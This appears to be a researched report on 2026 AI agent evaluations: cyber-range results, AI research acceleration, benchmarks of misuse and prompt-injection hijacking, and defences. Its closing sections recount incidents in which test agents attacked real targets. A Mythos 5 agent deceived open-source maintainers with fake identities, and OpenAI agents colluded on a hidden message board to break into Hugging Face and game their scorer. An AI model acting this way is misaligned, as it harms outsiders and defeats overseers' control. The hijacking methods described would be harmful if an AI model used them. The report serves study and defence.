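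In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

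To keep results comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. This lowers the scores, but without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt despite the limit. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulations, where the models were still improving when they reached the limit. According to AISI's list of publications, a later AISI study found that raising such limits also changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving.

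The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results and got 4.2 months. The agreement is encouraging because the two organisations used different tasks. But both sets of tasks consist of well-defined problems with clear right answers, so the agreement is only weak evidence about work that is harder to score.

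### The Last Ones

AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks, to find out whether agents can combine separate hacking skills into a complete attack. In one range, "The Last Ones", an agent has to complete 32 steps to take over a small corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours (Help Net Security, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, 2026).

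In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part.

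By May, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the newer version had done something no model had done before. A tester who had examined only the earlier version of Mythos Preview would have missed this improvement.

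If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance would require about 98.4%. Improving the success rate per step by about two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

AISI made this network easier to attack than most real ones. The agent began with access to the network, no people or security software defended it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

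### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer systems. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted attack route, so models had to find their own. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave no hints.

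The results came out on 1 December 2026. The table combines the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
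| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave this time as about five hours, but it was not typical. All these times are the agents' own, so they are not comparable with the 20 hours that a human would need for The Last Ones.

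AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said its chief executive, Henry de Zoete. The institute had already raised its forecasts of cyber ability repeatedly during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

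AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' abilities, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved their performance. But the models might do worse against a real company, because several features of the test helped them.

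The most important problem with the Zero Energy test was a misconfiguration that let the models reach the company's protected systems from the beginning, although they still had no login details. AISI had meant them to start outside those systems and break in. The test therefore measured what an attacker can do from inside a network, as The Last Ones had. AISI plans to correct this and test both starting positions separately.

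The network also had no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond, though its machines had automated protection. AISI had turned off one of the protections built into Windows because it did not work well with the simulation software, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

Other features make the network harder to compare with a real company's, but don't clearly favour either side. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, neglected equipment that attackers often exploit. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

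Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but it comes from people who know how badly many real networks are defended.

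A separate test suggests that the missing defenders matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that each isolate one skill. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI tested different targets, so their results do not necessarily conflict, and a position inside the network may explain much of the difference.

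AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. These safeguards limit who could use the models for an attack, but don't change what the models can do. The protection may not last long, because developers also release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Haigh said these models lag the most capable ones by four to six months, and expected some to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027. In its own comparison, made before the Astra models came out, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, but it did not claim to predict whether open-weight models would keep up with later jumps in capability.

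### Self-replication

AISI tests self-replication with a benchmark called RepliBench, and it has also looked more widely at abilities linked to autonomy.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

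Those findings are a year old and predate both Mythos Preview and the Astra models. To copy itself onto other people's computers, an agent would have to break into them, and agents have quickly become better at that since then. The reassuring part of the 2025 result is therefore the most likely to be out of date.

### Agents doing AI research

If agents can do AI research, each generation of models could help build a more capable one. In the extreme case, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help.

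Anthropic has set itself a threshold, reached when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached it. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

On 5 November, METR published its best guess that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had gained on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that Anthropic's use of its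 own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The disagreement with Anthropic's August statement is partly about which models to count. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, some too late for the August assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

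Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The benchmark index also covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have overestimated, but both figures could also be right. If just over half of the work that determines the pace of research went 12 times as fast and the rest went no faster, research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

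None of this shows that agents can do research without help. Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, and most of the acceleration came from using models as assistants. But METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", and OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

Agents did much worse when METR tested them on research without human help. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, on each further 1% improvement. It then gave six models the code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run, enough at that rate to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The best two, GPT-5.5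 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

Agents were still better value than people for small improvements. METR calls the budget at which agents and people give equal value the *expenditure horizon*, which it estimated at $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the models it tested were older than the ones behind Anthropic's acceleration.

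Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

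Records of agents' work inside companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark implies. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Anthropic had not published comparable detail, so Naam used little or no data from it and did not directly test METR's finding that research there had sped up.

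## Tests of whether agents can be misused or hijacked

Capability tests do not show who could use an agent to cause harm. A criminal could ask their own agent for help, in which case the public depends on the agent refusing. An outsider could also hijack someone else's agent by planting instructions, in which case the user depends on the agent ignoring them. An agent that is good at refusing criminals can still be easy to hijack, because recognising a harmful request is different from noticing that a harmless-looking one did not come from the user.

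### Harmful requests from the agent's own user

AISI's public benchmark for harmful requests, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), is a joint project with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, or 440 tasks counting variants with fewer details or an added hint. In one task, the user asks the agent to find someone who makes forged passports and order one by email. Each task requires between two and eight tools, usually in a particular order. The tools are imitations, so the agent doesn't send any real emails.

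AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes and records refusals separately. Refusal counts alone would be misleading because a *jailbreak* (a way of getting a model to do what its training should make it refuse) can also make the model less competent. For example, an agent that agrees to order a forged passport but writes to the wrong address is little use to a criminal. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the email went to the right person. Every task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the agent does similar work when it has no reason to refuse.

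The models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested in 2024 are now several generations old. The table gives results for four of them, with and without a ready-made jailbreak written for chatbots.

| Model | Refusals, plain request | Score, plain request | Refusals, jailbreak | Score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
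| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

Mistral Large 2 rarely refused harmful requests even without a jailbreak. For the other models, the jailbreak removed most refusals and barely reduced competence. Jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on their harmless counterparts. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests raised jailbroken GPT-4o's refusal rate from 13.6% to 89.4% but did not change Mistral Large 2's.

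These results suggested that refusal training for chatbots carried over only partly to agents. They did not show that the agents of 2024 could commit serious crimes, because the tasks were fairly easy and the simulated tools made them easier. The tests were only in English. They also allowed the user just one message, so AgentHarm did not measure what a criminal might achieve by arguing with the agent.

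Developers' own tests suggest that agents have become better at refusing since then. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the testing report a developer publishes when it releases a model), Anthropic says the model refuses malicious hacking-related requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, although it also refuses more legitimate ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another AI model probe its behaviour in about 3,200 simulated sessions, some of them attempts at misuse. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult cases taken from real use, with graders checking both what the agent did and what it told the user.

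The improvement is plausible because two companies found it with different methods. But each company chose its own test cases and mainly compared its new model with its own earlier ones, so readers cannot tell from the results which company's agents are safer or how often a determined criminal would still succeed.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. If a passenger types a command into the surname box of a booking form, a well-built website stores it as a surname. If programmers don't keep the two apart, attackers can use the form to send commands to the database behind it. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Gilles Walbrou of the security company DataDome compares agent hijacking to this old problem.

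CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* says that trusted instructions and outside material generally reach a language model in a single input, so the model has nothing equivalent to the surname box. The scaffold can label a hotel's web page as untrusted, and the developer can train the model to give such material less authority. But the label is part of the same input, and training makes the model more likely to respect the label but doesn't guarantee that it will.

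The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in outside content. A user booking a hotel room expects the agent to follow the website's directions for choosing dates and entering names. Another user may ask it to handle whatever a colleague has requested by email. The agent has to judge whether each instruction serves its user's purpose, and an attacker will try to make a malicious instruction look as though it does.

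Attackers have exploited this outside the laboratory. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told Clubic about a business that used agents to look for signs of attack in its security logs. The attackers got an agent to stop recording their activity and later to start again. This is a vendor's account of an unnamed customer, so outsiders cannot check it.

### The American hijacking study of January 2025

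CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo, a public test bed from the university ETH Zurich, to measure agent hijacking. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent works on a legitimate task from its user and encounters data containing an attack. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The institute tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks.

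The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the American and British institutes then designed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and a separate set to test them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so a developer who had tested only the standard attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, which suggests that a real attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the system.

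The American institute also tested attacks with more serious goals than those in AgentDojo: running a stranger's program on the user's computer, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and sending fraudulent emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three.

The average success rate across five goals of varying seriousness was 57%, but rates for individual goals differed widely. The agent would often run a malicious program, which could give an attacker access to the rest of the computer. It seldom completed a long scheme to steal and delete the user's files and then demand a ransom. CAISI argues that testers should report each goal separately, because an agent that rarely steals all of someone's files may matter more than one that often sends a harmless email.

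### What repeated attempts add

Attackers can often try again easily, for instance by sending another email. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all of 20 attempts fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64%.

In practice, attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate the risk. The American institute made 25 attempts at each of its five goals, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%. The likely explanation is that repeated attempts eventually achieve some goals, while attempts at others almost always fail.

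Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). The last column shows the simple sum applied to the success rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The calculation works fairly well for ten attempts but poorly for a hundred. Even so, persistent attackers succeeded in most cases against Opus 4.5, which stopped more than 95% of single attempts and did better than its rivals in this test.

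### Public competitions

Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents because a few specialists can think of only a limited number of attacks. AISI and several developers sponsored the competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 frontier models in 44 simulated workplaces. An automated judge assessed each claimed success, and AISI's experts could settle appeals.

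The participants made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of these, or about 3.4%, made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing private data or carrying out a forbidden transaction. Attacks succeeded against every model in the competition. Afterwards, the organisers ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most of the models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

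Participants could pose as the agent's user or hijack the agent by hiding instructions in material it would read. Attacks by supposed users succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and hijacking in 27.1%. (Both figures are higher than the 3.4% success rate per attempt because they are calculated per session.) The gap was wider when the aim was a forbidden action rather than a forbidden answer, with supposed users succeeding in 4.2% of sessions and hijacking in 36.8%. The models of early 2025 were therefore much better at resisting their own users than at resisting outsiders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference in a newer model.

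More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but its resistance to attack did not improve to match. Letting a model reason for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

Gray Swan's next large competition tested only hijacking and set a stricter condition for success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to read only an agent's final reply, so in nearly all scenarios an attack counted only if that reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an email assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would have received a normal-looking summary and missed the deadline.

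The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, so they did not run out of weaknesses to find, even in the stronger models.

Dziemian and colleagues again found no statistically significant link between capability and resistance to hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Among Anthropic's models, however, the more capable ones were harder to hijack. How a developer trains its models therefore seems to matter more than how capable they are. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that results like these can help people choose a model for their agents. In a separate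 evaluation, CAISI had found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

Attacks that worked on the strongest model were also the most dangerous to the others. The researchers tried the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on every other model from the competition, and the attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on each. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who finds a way past the best-defended agent may therefore be able to use the same attack on many other agents, including those from other companies.

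Unlike most criminals, the participants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an attacker who can insert one message. But that bound depends on the attackers' skill. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on its own copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while people found one in 13%.

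Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), recent rounds have focused on irreversible harm, such as leaked private data, destroyed files and unintended payments.

### The latest models

By mid-2026, Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in the benchmark from the spring 2025 competition. Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American institutes replaced it with a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5%. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based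 prompt injection*.

OpenAI also found a large improvement. In its hijacking tests, 0.21% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and then tested it with attacks of the same general kind. The result is good evidence that the training worked against such attacks, but weaker evidence of how well Astra would resist a different attacker.

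Results for a single model can vary widely between tests. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the rate had reached 78.6%. With Anthropic's extra safeguards on, the rate after 200 attacks was 57.1%.

Opus 4.8 did well on the new Gray Swan benchmark, but in another test that Anthropic ran without safeguards, attacks succeeded against it 31.5% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5, which belongs to Anthropic's most capable class of model. The less capable Sonnet 5 did best, at 0.93%. This fits the finding from both competitions that a model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks.

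Training a model on more attacks does not always make it harder to hijack. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden retrained one version of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). They then tried new attacks on both versions in 40 tasks, chosen because the original model was weak on them. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on more attacks in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of variations on a few methods. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons.

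The same researchers then trained agents on a wider variety of attacks and taught them to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against these agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the hardest tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent such attacks.

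### Limiting the damage when the model is fooled

Defenders reply that an agent doesn't have to be impossible to fool if it can do little harm. NIST's consultation notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions the long-standing security principle of *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the access it needs. An attacker who hijacks the Lisbon booking agent might still make it buy the wrong ticket, but if the agent's card has a limit of £250 and the agent cannot open the user's files, the attacker cannot empty a bank account or steal medical records. These limits also reduce the harm an agent can do if it oversteps its instructions without any attacker.

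Asking users to approve data transfers can also protect them. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI safeguard that detects when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what the agent would send and waits for approval. This can work even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, as long as separate software intercepts the transfer and displays its actual contents. A confirmation message written by the hijacked model would be much less useful because it could mislead the user. Participants in Gray Swan's hijacking competition regularly got agents to give their users innocent-looking replies.

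Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are important enough to need confirmation. Sending a file to a stranger is an obvious candidate, but few users would want to confirm every time an assistant marks an email as read. The missed contract deadline shows that an attacker can do expensive damage through an action that looks trivial.

Restricting an agent's tools requires its owner to know what those tools do. Ox Security, a company that sells protection against attacks through such tools, examined more than 540,000 publicly available software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26% of the "agent skills" (add-ons that teach an agent a task) the company flagged as suspicious contained hidden instructions or similar manipulation. That is a share of suspicious skills, not of all skills, so it doesn't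 show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. It does suggest that attackers see no need to break into a system if they can manipulate an agent that already has access.

Defences can also stop an agent from doing its job. The study reported by Help Net Security tested a filter called PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags as suspicious, including any useful information in it. Under one type of attack, the filter blocked most hijackings, but the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks. Tight permissions also limit what an agent can do. Without a payment tool, the Lisbon agent could not spend the user's money on an attacker's behalf, but the user would have to buy the ticket themselves. Security researchers told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the advantages of agents were worth the risk, given the passwords and permissions they need.

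## Incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, some agents given hacking exercises by AISI, OpenAI or Anthropic attacked real targets to complete them. Nobody had hijacked the agents or asked them to harm a real person or company. The three organisations disclosed their cases between 21 July and 4 August.

The exercises were of a common type called *capture the flag*, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. As in many capability tests, the models ran without some of the public versions' safeguards.

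### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

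One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of these actions in a single effort. While searching the code-sharing site GitHub for words related to its exercise, the agent found a real, public project and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It then proposed a change containing malicious code. If the maintainers had accepted the change, it could have affected anyone who later installed the program.

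The agent looked up the project's two maintainers and emailed them under invented names. When a stranger warned on the project's public page that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then endorsed the code there under a second invented identity. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical paper. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own reply so it would look like independent feedback. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and considered starting again under a new name.

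The stranger was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with after more than 20 internships had turned him down. Reuters (2026) found him and checked his story against archived messages and emails. Demir said he had thought the agent was a person because he could tell it was lying. He also said the replies had made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, so he asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code, and it confirmed his suspicion. The project's creator eventually rejected the change "for security reasons".

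According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the code. Reuters adds that someone who happened to be looking, and who nearly doubted himself, had publicly warned the maintainer. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agent came closest to causing harm when a suspicious member of the public opened its code in an isolated environment and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. It also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them, the kind of hijacking that human attackers had practised in Gray Swan's competitions. One agent offered in public messages to cooperate with other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind.

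On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff soon found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general monitoring of AISI's network rather than of the test itself, and the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

### Why AISI's agents did it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task and kept looking for a way through. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI gives several reasons why the search went so far:

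- In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope.
- The internet connection was open, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened.
- The instructions did not forbid the agent to use the internet against outsiders or to manipulate people. AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

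The faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. This explains how the agents could reach real targets, but it explains less well why they chose to, since agents in the other 112 runs stayed within the limits of the test. AISI accepts that its design enabled the behaviour to some degree, but says it did not expect anything so extensive or severe.

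AISI also does not know what the agent believed was real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the technical report found that the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, but seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. AISI calls the evidence mixed, and later ran experiments on Mythos 5 to study its behaviour further. The maintainers would have received the same malicious code whatever the agent believed, but its beliefs matter for predicting what the model would do to people it recognised as real.

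### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

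OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. However, they all downloaded software from the same internal service, and on 8 July some of them found a way to use it as a message board. Most of these agents had tasks with no solution, though neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym's designers had intended any to be unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

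METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

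According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag, so they wanted to find out how that check worked. Before METR's account, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

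OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows more clearly than in AISI's case what they believed was real. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and Hugging Face as an unrelated outside service, but continued because it wanted to reach its goal. METR concluded that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

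Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This is relevant to Hammond and colleagues' speculation that a group of agents could develop goals or abilities that no member has. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached. The group's overall goal was less novel, since each stuck agent already had a reason to want a way past the scoring program.

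In its technical report, OpenAI says agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code along with limited internal data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

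### The signs that OpenAI missed

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company on 17 July because it was worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research systems prompted a separate investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

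OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The technical report gives the sequence:

1. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it needed. Others began replying to notes like this.
2. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
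3. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run and its improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
4. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared software service made it crash. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it.
5. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running the next day.

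OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

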